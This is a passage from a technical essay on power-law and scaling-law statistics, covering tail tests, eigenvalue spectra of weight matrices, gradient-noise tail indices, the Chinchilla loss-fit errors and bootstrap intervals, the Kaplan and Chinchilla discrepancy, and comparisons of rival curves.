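A positive R favours the first distribution. Dividing R by √n times the standard deviation of the individual differences shows whether its sign could be due to chance. The usual alternatives to the power law are the exponential, the stretched exponential, the log-normal (in which ln x is normally distributed) and the power law with an exponential cut-off, x^(−α)·e^(−λx). The last of these reduces to the pure power law when λ = 0, so it always fits at least as well, and the test needs a correction for that.

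### What 100 values can show

Suppose that 100 values lie above x_min and come from a power law with α = 2.5. The standard error of the estimated α is fairly small, 1.5/√100 = 0.15, but the largest value will typically be only about 22 times x_min, so the tail covers about 1.3 decades.

On logarithmic axes, the local slope of a log-normal density steepens by 2.3/σ² per decade, where σ is the standard deviation of ln x. Near a power law, an estimate of this steepening from n tail values has a standard error of about 2.3·(α − 1)²/√n, which is 0.5 per decade for the 100 values. The slope would therefore have to steepen by about 1 per decade, say from 2 to 3, for the steepening to reach two standard errors. A log-normal with σ = 2 steepens by only 0.58 per decade, so detecting it would take roughly 320 tail values (own calculation).

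Simulations by Clauset and colleagues are consistent with this. Samples of about 100 values or fewer from a log-normal with σ = 2, and even from an exponential, had an average p-value above 0.1.

They then applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets for which others had proposed a power law. Seven failed the plausibility test. By my count, their final verdicts, which also take rival distributions into account, were as follows.

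| Support for a power law | Data sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good: no rival is plausible | 1 | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: fits, but so do rivals | 10 | City populations, citations, deaths in terrorist attacks |
| Only with an exponential cut-off | 10 | Earthquakes, solar flares, telephone calls |
| None | 3 | Sizes of web downloads, wealth of the richest Americans |

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" could rule out the log-normal for only one of its 24 data sets, the web downloads, and the power law failed there as well. US city populations are typical. With 580 cities in the tail, the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.76, but the log-normal fit about as well. The paper's procedure also gave exponents that differed from some published ones. For a network of interacting proteins, it gave 3.1 ± 0.3, where an earlier study had reported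 2.44.

### Objections to the procedure

The procedure treats the values as independent. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated up to 100,000 values that follow a power law exactly in the long run, but with each value depending on the one before. The test rejected the power law in almost every large sample. Correlated values carry less information than the same number of independent values, so they stray further from the curve than the independent artificial data do. In this example, two values were independent only if they were at least 407 steps apart, which left about 245 effective observations. When Gerlach and Altmann shuffled the data and tested only that many values, the rejection rate returned to the intended 5 per cent.

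They also tested four laws on real data, two of them power laws. The standard test rejected all four. With the effective sample size, it no longer rejected three of them, although they call the result for word frequencies uncertain. This is weak evidence for the three laws. The effective sample size for the earthquake record is only about 75 (own calculation), down from 59,555 events, and a test on so few values has little power to reject a law. They also say that failing to reject a law never confirms it.

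Very large samples cause the opposite difficulty, since they expose deviations too small to matter. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) reports word-frequency fits with a high R-squared and a very low p-value at the same time. The dispute over scale-free networks, in which the number of links per node follows a power law, turned largely on this. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) applied the procedure to nearly 1,000 networks and found the strongest level of evidence in 4 per cent. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that nobody should expect an exact power law from a noisy process. They allow

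P(k) = ℓ(k)·k^(−γ),

where ℓ may be any function that varies slowly enough that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 as k grows. By this definition they counted 49 per cent of the undirected networks in their collection as power laws.

The definition used by Voitalov and colleagues suits theories about very large networks, where γ determines the behaviour. But it restricts only the limit of infinite k, so no finite sample can contradict it, and they say that a hypothesis test is impossible. They instead check whether three estimators agree on an exponent below 5, a threshold they call arbitrary. An author who falls back on this weaker definition should not claim to have tested whether the data satisfy it.

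In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule for choosing x_min on data that follow a power law from the smallest value up, where it is best to keep all the data. The rule discarded more than half the data in about 8 per cent of large samples. The typical error of the exponent was 37 per cent larger than with all the data, and nominal 95 per cent intervals missed the true value more than 8 per cent of the time. For samples of 100, the error increased by 33 per cent, which would raise the error in the worked example from 0.15 to 0.20 (own calculation).

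Corral and Deluca (2012), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, add that the method sometimes rejects simulated data with a true power-law tail and works badly when the tail has an upper limit. Their alternative fits both the lower and upper ends of the range. No rule seems to be best for all data. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026), a likelihood fit for whole numbers had a typical error of 0.02 on one family of simulated data and 0.37 on another, where the simple formula's typical error was 0.23. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 rules and note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty that comes from choosing a cutoff. Repeating the whole fit on resampled data, including the choice of cutoff, at least shows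 that uncertainty.

Sometimes the data are available only as a histogram, for example in an old figure. Virkar and Clauset adapted the procedure to such data and derived the standard error for bins whose edges grow by a constant factor c. With 100 values and α = 2.5, binning raises the error only from 0.150 to 0.157 if each bin is twice as wide as the last. If each is ten times as wide, the error rises to 0.24, as if 60 of the 100 values were missing (own calculation). Wide bins also make it harder to distinguish a power law from other distributions, because they hide curvature in the tail.

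### The eigenvalues of weight matrices

Martin and Mahoney developed the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, which uses a layer's eigenvalues to assess it. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) summarises the stages they describe. The eigenvalues start out like those of a random matrix, then a few large ones separate from the rest, and finally the upper part spreads into a heavy tail. The theory's practical appeal is that it provides a score for each layer without needing training data or test data.

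Several training and compression methods now build on that score. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, describe methods that treat layers with a high exponent as under-trained and raise their learning rate, and others that use the exponent to decide how many weights to delete from each layer. *AlphaQ* (2026) uses it to decide how many bits to store per weight, and *HTMuon* (2026) is a training method based on the premise that heavier tails go with better models. The evidence for that premise is largely correlational. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) points out that Martin and Mahoney compared exponents with the reported accuracy of published models and did not establish a predictive relationship under controlled conditions.

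Many of these methods use the Hill estimator. It applies the maximum-likelihood formula to the k largest eigenvalues, where the analyst chooses k, and uses the next largest eigenvalue as the cutoff.

A random matrix makes a good null model. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, as in many untrained networks, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a definite maximum and no power-law tail. For a large square matrix, applying the formula to the upper half of the eigenvalues gives 2.1, and applying it to the upper tenth gives 6.5. For a matrix with the proportions 512 to 100, the upper half gives 3.8 (own calculation). Two of these numbers lie between 2 and 4, the range that practitioners interpret as a sign of good regularisation, although nothing has been learned. That range comes from the tool WeightWatcher, which may choose a different cutoff, so the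 comparison is loose. But it shows that an exponent means little without k and the result for a random matrix of the same shape.

The difference between 2.1 and 3.8 comes only from the shape of the matrix. Hu and colleagues call this aspect ratio bias. The eigenvalues of a long, narrow random matrix lie closer together than those of a square one, so the formula returns a higher exponent and the layer looks under-trained. Their example is the 512 × 100 last layer of an image classifier. To remove the bias, they cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed shape, pool the eigenvalues of its blocks and fit the exponent to the pooled eigenvalues.

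The correction was tested by deleting weights from language models and measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 80 per cent of the weights of LLaMA-7B removed, using the corrected exponents reduced perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4. With 70 per cent of the weights of LLaMA-13B removed by a cruder method, perplexity fell from 2,029 to 414. These improvements don't show that the eigenvalues follow a power law, because the Hill estimate depends only on the average logarithm of the large eigenvalues relative to the cutoff. This average is a reasonable measure of spread for any distribution, and it can rank layers usefully even if the tail is log-normal.

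The shape of a tail is hard to determine when the tail is short. With n values in the tail, a power law typically covers log₁₀(n)/(α − 1) decades. For 100 eigenvalues and α = 4, this is two thirds of a decade, and by the formula used for the worked example, a bend would be detectable only if the local slope steepened by about 4 per decade (own calculation). *SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, acknowledges strong finite-size effects. It compares layers with simulated matrices whose elements have a power-law tail with index μ. The eigenvalues of an infinitely large matrix of this kind should have the exponent 1 + μ/2, but the fitted exponents in finite matrices are higher. For matrices of the size it simulated, an exponent above 6 is uninformative because so little tail remains. It nevertheless reports fitted exponents between 2 and 6 for 80 to 90 per cent of layers in large trained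 networks.

Comparisons with other distributions have not favoured a pure power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared power-law, exponential and log-normal fits on matrices from transformers. For one matrix, the power law consistently fitted better than the exponential. But the comparison with the log-normal was consistent with Clauset and colleagues' warning that it is very hard to distinguish from a power law.

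*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) addressed the shortage of eigenvalues by training 100 small networks in the same way and pooling the eigenvalues of each layer, which gave 51,200 for most layers. A log-normal, a stretched exponential or a truncated power law then fit them better than a power law. The appendix gives the significance level as 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05. This is the largest sample of its kind discussed here, but with so many values, a test would detect even a trivial deviation from a power law. Also, if the 100 networks have slightly different cutoffs or exponents, the pooled eigenvalues need not follow a power law even if each network's eigenvalues do. A fairer test would also report how far the pooled curve departs from a straight line on a log-log plot.

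The p-value can also mislead when the data are eigenvalues, because the bootstrap draws independent values. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix repel one another, so they are spaced more evenly than independent values. This makes D smaller than in the bootstrap samples, so the test may accept a power law too easily, the reverse of what Gerlach and Altmann found for their data. If the matrix elements have very heavy tails, the largest eigenvalues behave much more like independent draws, according to a theorem cited in *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026). Trained matrices could resemble either case, so it is safer to calibrate the test on simulated matrices than on independent numbers.

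### Gradient noise

Gradient noise arises because each training step averages the gradient over a small batch of examples instead of all the data. By the central limit theorem, the error of an average over many independent examples is nearly Gaussian if single examples have finite variance. If their variance is infinite, the average can approach a different limit, an α-stable distribution. Its tail index a lies between 0 and 2, where 2 is the Gaussian case. For a below 2, the tail of the density falls as x^(−(1+a)), so a tail index of 1.5 corresponds to a power-law exponent of 2.5, and a comparison between papers that report different quantities must account for this difference of one.

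Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the noise is of this second kind. They found heavy tails across several architectures, data sets and loss functions. If they are right, the noise occasionally makes large jumps. In their theory, these jumps move training out of narrow minima of the loss and into wide ones, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data.

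The work reported at greater length in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* did not use the procedure of Clauset and colleagues, for good reasons. That paper explains that general-purpose tail estimators can fail on stable distributions. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) confirms that the Hill estimator behaves badly as the stability index a approaches 2. At a = 1.99, the power-law tail overtakes the Gaussian-looking middle only among roughly the largest one in a thousand values (own calculation), so a sample of ordinary size contains hardly any of the tail.

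The alternative they chose relies on how sums grow. Adding K independent values from a stable distribution gives a result K^(1/a) times as large as a single value, so

1/â = [mean of ln|sum of K values| − mean of ln|single value|]/ln K.

This method uses all the data, but it yields a tail index only if the distribution is stable. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) makes this objection. The method assumes infinite variance whenever a is below 2, then estimates from finite data how heavy the infinite tail is.

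The formula can indicate a heavy tail where there is none. Suppose half the noise values come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard deviation 10, because they belong to weights with different sensitivities. If an analyst pools them at random in groups of K = 100, the formula gives a tail index of about 1.5 (own calculation), even though every value comes from a Gaussian.

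*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks for a Gaussian shape without assuming a stable distribution, to individual entries of the gradient in AlexNet. Only a small part of the noise failed. The noise that passed also had an estimated tail index of 2, and larger batches made the noise more Gaussian. Passing the test doesn't prove that the noise is Gaussian, since a sample of a few hundred values could easily miss a rare large jump. But the result is hard to reconcile with strongly heavy tails in all the noise.

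For a fixed network and a finite training set, the noise has finite variance, because there are only finitely many possible batches and so the noise has a maximum. It is still an open question whether a power law holds over a useful range below that maximum.

Later work claims that the weights, rather than the gradient noise, have a heavy tail. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* summarises a 2021 result by Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu. Even for a simple quadratic loss, the long-run fluctuations of the weights can have a heavy tail, and the step size, the batch size and the curvature of the loss determine the tail index. The multiplicative noise described earlier can produce this tail even if the gradient of every example has finite variance. Evidence that gradient noise is Gaussian therefore doesn't refute the claim about the weights.

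The index is still hard to measure in a real network. *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2022) used an estimator that assumes a stable distribution. Averages of heavy-tailed values approach such a distribution, so it first averaged the weights over 1,000 training steps. It then estimated one index per layer, averaged over the layers and compared the result with test accuracy. Weights within a layer can differ in scale just as gradients do, which could lower the estimated index, as in the example with two Gaussians. An analyst can test for this by centring each weight's fluctuations, dividing them by their median size before pooling, and checking whether the index stays below 2.

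## Estimating a loss scaling law and its uncertainty

No formula gives the best-fitting values for a loss curve with a floor, so a program has to search for them, and the result can depend on where the search starts and when it stops. This differs from estimating the exponent of a distribution's tail, where two analysts who agree on the cutoff will get the same estimate because they can calculate it from a formula.

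The usual curve gives the loss as a function of both the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this form after training more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They interpret E as the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable, the second term as the penalty for limited model size, and the third as the penalty for limited training. The study is usually called Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it. Checking whether the form itself is right requires comparing it with rival curves.

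### How the fit works

For each run, let z be the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. The standard method minimises the total of the Huber loss,

H(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − δ/2) otherwise,

with δ = 0.001. A run that misses the curve by more than about 0.1 per cent therefore counts roughly in proportion to its error instead of the square of its error, so a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit.

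The total can have several local minima. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a local search, which only moves downhill, from every point on a grid of starting values and kept the best result. The grid had five values each for ln E, α and β and six each for ln A and ln B, which gives 4,500 starting points (own calculation).

The exponents determine how to divide a computing budget. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed C means D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

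α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β).

Replacing D once more and solving for N gives the best model size,

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β).

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and with ten times the compute, the model should be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as many tokens. If a is instead 0.73, as Kaplan and colleagues found, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens (own calculation).

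The power law for the best model size follows from giving N and D separate terms and adding them, so it is not an additional finding. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the logarithm of the best size bent downwards at high budgets, which this formula cannot reproduce, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

Many laboratories avoid the five-parameter search by training models of different sizes at each of several budgets, fitting a parabola to the loss against log N, and taking its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) shows that this method is biased even without noise, because the true curve is lopsided unless α = β. With the published Chinchilla exponents, and sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the best one, the recommended number of tokens is 5 per cent too low at every budget (own calculation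 from the paper's intercepts). Because the percentage error is constant, it does not change the exponent *a*.

Badly centred model sizes cause larger errors. When Czech and colleagues refitted published data from Meta's Llama 3 models, fitting parabolas gave a recommended token count about 60 per cent higher than fitting the whole formula directly. They estimate that this error would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute budget for the largest model. The two methods nearly agreed once they removed the compute budgets where the tested sizes were off-centre or the curve was too flat.

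### The floor and the exponent

E does not appear in the formula for a, but it affects the estimates of α and β. Take the invented curve L = 1 + x^(−0.3) again, measured over two decades, from x = 1 to x = 100. If the analyst sets E at 0.9, the apparent excess is 0.1 + x^(−0.3), and its local slope is

0.3·x^(−0.3)/(0.1 + x^(−0.3)).

The slope falls from 0.27 at the start of the range to 0.21 at the end. If E is set at 1.1 instead, the slope rises from 0.33 to 0.50 (own calculation). The exponent is too small when E is set too low and too large when E is set too high.

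The mistake may not be visible in the data. At five sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis, a power law with an exponent of 0.25 and a floor of 0.9 stays within 0.9 per cent of the true loss. But at about 150 times the largest measured size, it falls below 1, a loss that the true curve never reaches (own calculation).

Estimating E along with the exponent avoids this choice but makes the exponent less precise. With nine sizes over the same two decades and a random error of 1 per cent in each loss, the standard error of the exponent is 0.007 (about 2 per cent of its value) if E is known and 0.035 (about 12 per cent) if it is not (own calculation). A longer range of sizes helps because the fit can locate the floor only where the curve has begun to flatten.

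### The Chinchilla intervals

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each budget from all their training curves gave 0.50, the parabolas gave 0.49, and the five-parameter fit gave 0.46. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating each method on 100 random samples of 80 per cent of the data. The 80 per cent intervals were 0.488 to 0.502 for the first method, 0.462 to 0.534 for the second, and 0.454 to 0.455 for the third.

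The same table gives an interval of 0.542 to 0.543 for the exponent for the best number of tokens, which was a warning sign. That exponent is 1 − a, so its interval should have been 0.545 to 0.546 (own calculation).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the five-parameter fit. They had to reconstruct the losses, to within about 0.01, from a figure that showed each run as a coloured dot. They then refitted the formula to 240 runs, leaving out five that had very few tokens for their size.

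| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a | 0.46 | 0.513 (0.018) |

The floor and the data exponent rose together, as in the invented example. The original fit implies an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit implies about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

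With a standard error of 0.018, the 80 per cent interval for *a* is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 2,500 (50²) times the 240 runs in the refit, or 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

Rounding caused part of the original formula's poor fit. The paper prints β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, using the rounded value increases the data term by 13 per cent, which adds about 0.04 to a loss of just over 2 (own calculation).

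The rest came from the search, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The program averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. An average over 400 runs is 400 times smaller than the sum, so the improvement at each step fell below the stopping threshold before the search had converged. The search also stopped too early in every bootstrap repetition, when the parameters had hardly moved from their starting values, so the repetitions agreed closely and the estimates looked more precise than they were.

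Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the lower value of 0.46 to the early stop. Hoffmann and colleagues had reasonably attributed it to the bend in the best model size and to the Huber loss, which treated the smaller runs as outliers.

The refit's weak point is that it omits five runs. Including them raises β to 0.452 and nearly triples its standard error, to 0.054. The table for this second fit still lists a as 0.512, but the exponents listed with it imply 0.57 (own calculation).

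Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked whether errors in reading colours had widened the new interval. They used the coordinates stored in the file to decode 115 runs from a figure that shows the loss on an axis. With the original bootstrap procedure, they found a ≈ 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001. They could reproduce the narrow interval by starting each repetition from the fit to the full data instead of from scratch (a warm start).

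Sun and Xiao's observation about the warm starts is consistent with the early-stopping account. The starting point should usually matter little when every search runs until it converges, but if the search stops early, a warm start keeps every repetition near the same values.

None of this undermined the paper's main recommendation. All three methods now give an exponent a near 0.5, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and the same training compute. But for budgets of 10^26 operations or more, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is consistent with a wide range, from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

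### Fits that agree on the data but not beyond it

A search can also converge and still miss the best fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard method, with 3,125 starting points, to four published sets of runs, including those from Chinchilla and Llama 3. They then looked for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well, and kept those with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training budget. These two fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, depending on the data set.

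These factors overstate the uncertainty that the data leave, because the standard fits were not the best available. Their fitting loss was 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. Using more starting points usually improved the fit, but on the Llama 3 data a grid of 32 found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

Whether such an excess matters depends on the number of runs. If the errors in log loss follow a double-exponential distribution, minimising absolute errors is the maximum-likelihood method, and a fit to n runs whose total absolute error is a fraction f above the minimum has a log-likelihood that is lower by about n·ln(1 + f). For the smallest of the four sets, which has 81 runs, an excess of 2 per cent lowers the log-likelihood by 1.6, just inside the usual 95 per cent limit of 1.9 for a single quantity. An excess of 180 per cent lowers it by 83 (own calculation). No reasonable interval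 would include a fit that bad, so any ambiguity it adds comes from poor optimisation.

Measuring the excess requires knowing the true minimum, which Mlodozeniec and Frei find with a method called branch and bound. They rewrite each term A·x^(−α) as K·r^s, where K is the term's value at the smallest x in the data, r = e^(−α), and s = ln(x/x_min), which is never negative. In this form, raising E, K or r never lowers the predicted loss at any data point. Within a box of parameter values, the prediction at each point is therefore lowest at the corner where every parameter is smallest and highest at the corner where every parameter is largest.

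For example, if the formula has one such term and the box limits E to between 1.0 and 1.2 and K to between 0.5 and 0.6, every prediction at the smallest x, where s = 0, lies between 1.5 and 1.8. If the measured loss there is 2.0, every fit in the box misses it by at least 10 per cent (own calculation). Adding up these minimum errors over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

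If that bound is worse than the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation for each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. This proves that no appreciably better fit exists within the ranges searched, which no grid of starting points can prove, however fine.

A similar search finds the highest and lowest predictions among all fits close to the minimum, and it shows that predictions can remain ambiguous even with perfect optimisation. In an artificial example with ten data points and a three-parameter formula, two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum implied compute needs that differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the training range. By the formula above, their log-likelihoods differ by at most 0.1 (own calculation), so the data barely favour either. Mlodozeniec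 and Frei made the example ambiguous on purpose by joining two power laws with different exponents, so it does not show how common the problem is. For the five-parameter formula, certifying the range of predictions at tight enough tolerances took too much computation, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from local searches. A complete search could only increase them.

Sampling error is the amount by which the fit would change if the same networks were trained again from different random starting points. Each loss in the four data sets comes from a single run, and branch and bound treats it as exact. A bootstrap estimates sampling error, but only if the analyst finds the minimum separately for each repetition. More runs at the same sizes reduce this error, but they do little to resolve ambiguity if two curves nearly coincide over the whole measured range. In that case, the analyst needs larger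 models or should report the range of predictions instead of one curve.

Poor optimisation is the easiest of these problems to fix. For fixed α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares gives their best values directly. Czech and colleagues use this to search over only α and β, where even a very fine grid takes little compute. But the shortcut requires squared errors in the loss itself, and Mlodozeniec and Frei report, anecdotally, that fits to the logarithm of the loss extrapolate better.

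### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The choice of training runs and the way of counting their parameters can change an exponent much more than the fit does. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) showed this for the gap between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They approximated Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed it step by step on two data sets. They started from Kaplan's original value of 0.88, not the better-known 0.73, which includes a correction for batch size.

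| Set-up, each row adding to the one before | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal signals into a prediction for every word in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by about 10 per cent in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest. The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each weight change) rises to its full value. Kaplan's warmup was so long that small models needed extra tokens to get past it. This made the best model size too small at low budgets, so the best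 size seemed to grow too fast as the budget increased. Large batches also left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning rate decay schedule was responsible. Matching the schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row is about 0.5 without any decay.

Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which could have biased their result towards that ratio. They estimate from their existing runs that tuning each ratio separately would have made little difference.

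Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, approached the question mainly through algebra. Kaplan's parameter count, N, leaves out the vocabulary and position parameters, called embeddings. The total with them is roughly N + 47,491·N^(1/3). At N = 1 million, the embeddings outnumber the other parameters by almost five to one, while at 1 billion they add less than 5 per cent (own calculation). Putting this relation into the Chinchilla formula gives a best N that is no longer a power law in compute, though a power law still fits tolerably over a limited range. For simulated models of Kaplan's sizes, the fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla parameters and 0.78 with the refitted ones. Five very small models that Pearce and Song trained gave an exponent of 0.74 when the parameter count excluded embeddings and 0.49 when it included them.

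Omitting embeddings changes the fitted exponent because the omitted share varies with model size. The parameter counts printed in the Chinchilla paper also differ from those implied by its model descriptions, by up to 15 per cent, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the choice of count hardly affects the fit. Multiplying every N by the same factor changes A but not α. Adding a constant c to every N multiplies the local slope of the model-size term by (N + c)/N, which is far from 1 only for small models. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, and when Schaeffer and colleagues varied c between about −40 million and +40 million, the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Leaving out embeddings acts like a negative c, so it lowers α and raises a.

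Pearce and Song regard the parameter count as the main cause of the disagreement. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer accounts for a little under half of the change, and warmup and tuning account for most of the rest. The two explanations differ partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues started from 0.88.

Omitting the loss floor E explains a related discrepancy in the exponent for loss against compute. One of Kaplan's fits omitted E and gave an exponent of 0.057, whereas the Chinchilla parameters imply 0.155 to 0.178 for the loss above E. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve without a floor to simulated Chinchilla losses, using Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting parameters, the exponent fell to between 0.066 and 0.069.

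These problems were not visible in the usual statistics. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, R-squared was above 0.99 in every row of the table. On RefinedWeb, the 95 per cent interval for a was 0.82 to 0.85 with Kaplan's choices and 0.49 to 0.50 after tuning. Each interval may correctly describe the random error of its own set-up, but neither includes the effect of choosing that set-up. Measuring that effect requires repeating the experiment with different choices.

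## Comparing rival curves and testing extrapolation

A fitting program returns an exponent for any falling curve, so even a precise exponent does not show that the loss follows a power law. Testing that requires fitting other formulas to the same data and comparing how closely each matches the measured loss, preferably on models larger than any used in the fit. Likelihood-ratio tests make a similar comparison for the tails of distributions.

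### The rivals

The formulas differ most clearly in the local slope of the excess, L − E.

| Formula for the loss | Constants | Local slope of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with offset, E + A·x^(−α) | 3 | Constant |
| Broken power law with one break | 6 | Changes from one constant value to another |
| Stretched exponential, E + A·exp(−(x/τ)^γ) | 4 | Grows by a factor of 10^γ per decade |
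| Exponential, E + A·e^(−cx) | 3 | Grows tenfold per decade |
| Logarithm, a − b·ln x | 2 | No floor: the loss itself reaches zero |

The stretched exponential is the hardest to exclude. It is an ordinary exponential when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.05 its log-log slope steepens by only 12 per cent per decade (own calculation), and few loss curves are measured precisely enough to show such a small change.

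Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, took the broken power law from astrophysics. Their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ),

where dᵢ is the position of the i-th break, cᵢ the change in slope there and fᵢ the width of the bend. It can describe curves that rise before they fall, which a power law with offset cannot. The price is three more constants for every break, and with enough breaks it fits any smooth curve.

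### Scoring the rivals

Extra constants never make the best fit worse, so a direct comparison of errors favours the most flexible formula. Information criteria penalise each constant. For n points with Gaussian errors of equal size, the Akaike information criterion is

AIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + 2k,

where SSR is the sum of squared errors, k is the number of fitted constants, and a lower value is better. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2k with k·ln n, a heavier penalty from eight points upwards.

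An example from memory research shows that the preferred curve can depend on whether the AIC is corrected for small samples. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* fitted a power function with two constants and a sum of two exponentials with four to data from four people, including Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had tested his own memory in 1880. R-squared was at least 0.97 for every fit. The AIC favoured the power function by 7.5 for Ebbinghaus, but it favoured the exponentials by 5.0 and 7.9 for two of the others and by a negligible 0.5 for the third. Each forgetting curve had only seven points, and many loss curves have no more. For so few points, the usual advice is to add 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC. This correction raises the AIC of the exponentials by at least 17 more than that of the power function, so the power function is then favoured for all four people (own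 calculation).

A more direct test is to hold out the largest models. The analyst fits every rival curve to the smaller models only, predicts the losses of the larger ones, and compares the prediction errors with the variation in loss between training runs. It is best to choose the size cutoff before looking at the results and to repeat the test with several cutoffs.

The next table does this for the invented curve used earlier, L = 1 + x^(−0.3), without noise. Each formula is fitted by least squares to the curve's values at five sizes from 1 to 100 (own calculation). Fixing γ at 0.2 leaves the stretched exponential with three free constants, the same number as the true formula.

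| Formula | Typical error in the fit | Error at 1,000 | Error at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 3.4% | −27% | −57% |
| Power law without offset | 2.2% | −14% | −28% |
| Exponential with offset | 3.3% | +16% | +23% |
| Stretched exponential with offset | 0.4% | +6% | +12% |
| Power law with offset (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stretched exponential is the wrong formula, but it fits all five points to within 0.6 per cent. If each loss had a random error of 1 per cent, no criterion could reliably reject it. Adding one model ten times larger than the rest would probably show that it is wrong.

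### Beating a weak rival

In the same example, the stretched exponential's mean squared error is about 60 times smaller than the plain exponential's (own calculation), so a formula can fit much better than an exponential and still be wrong.

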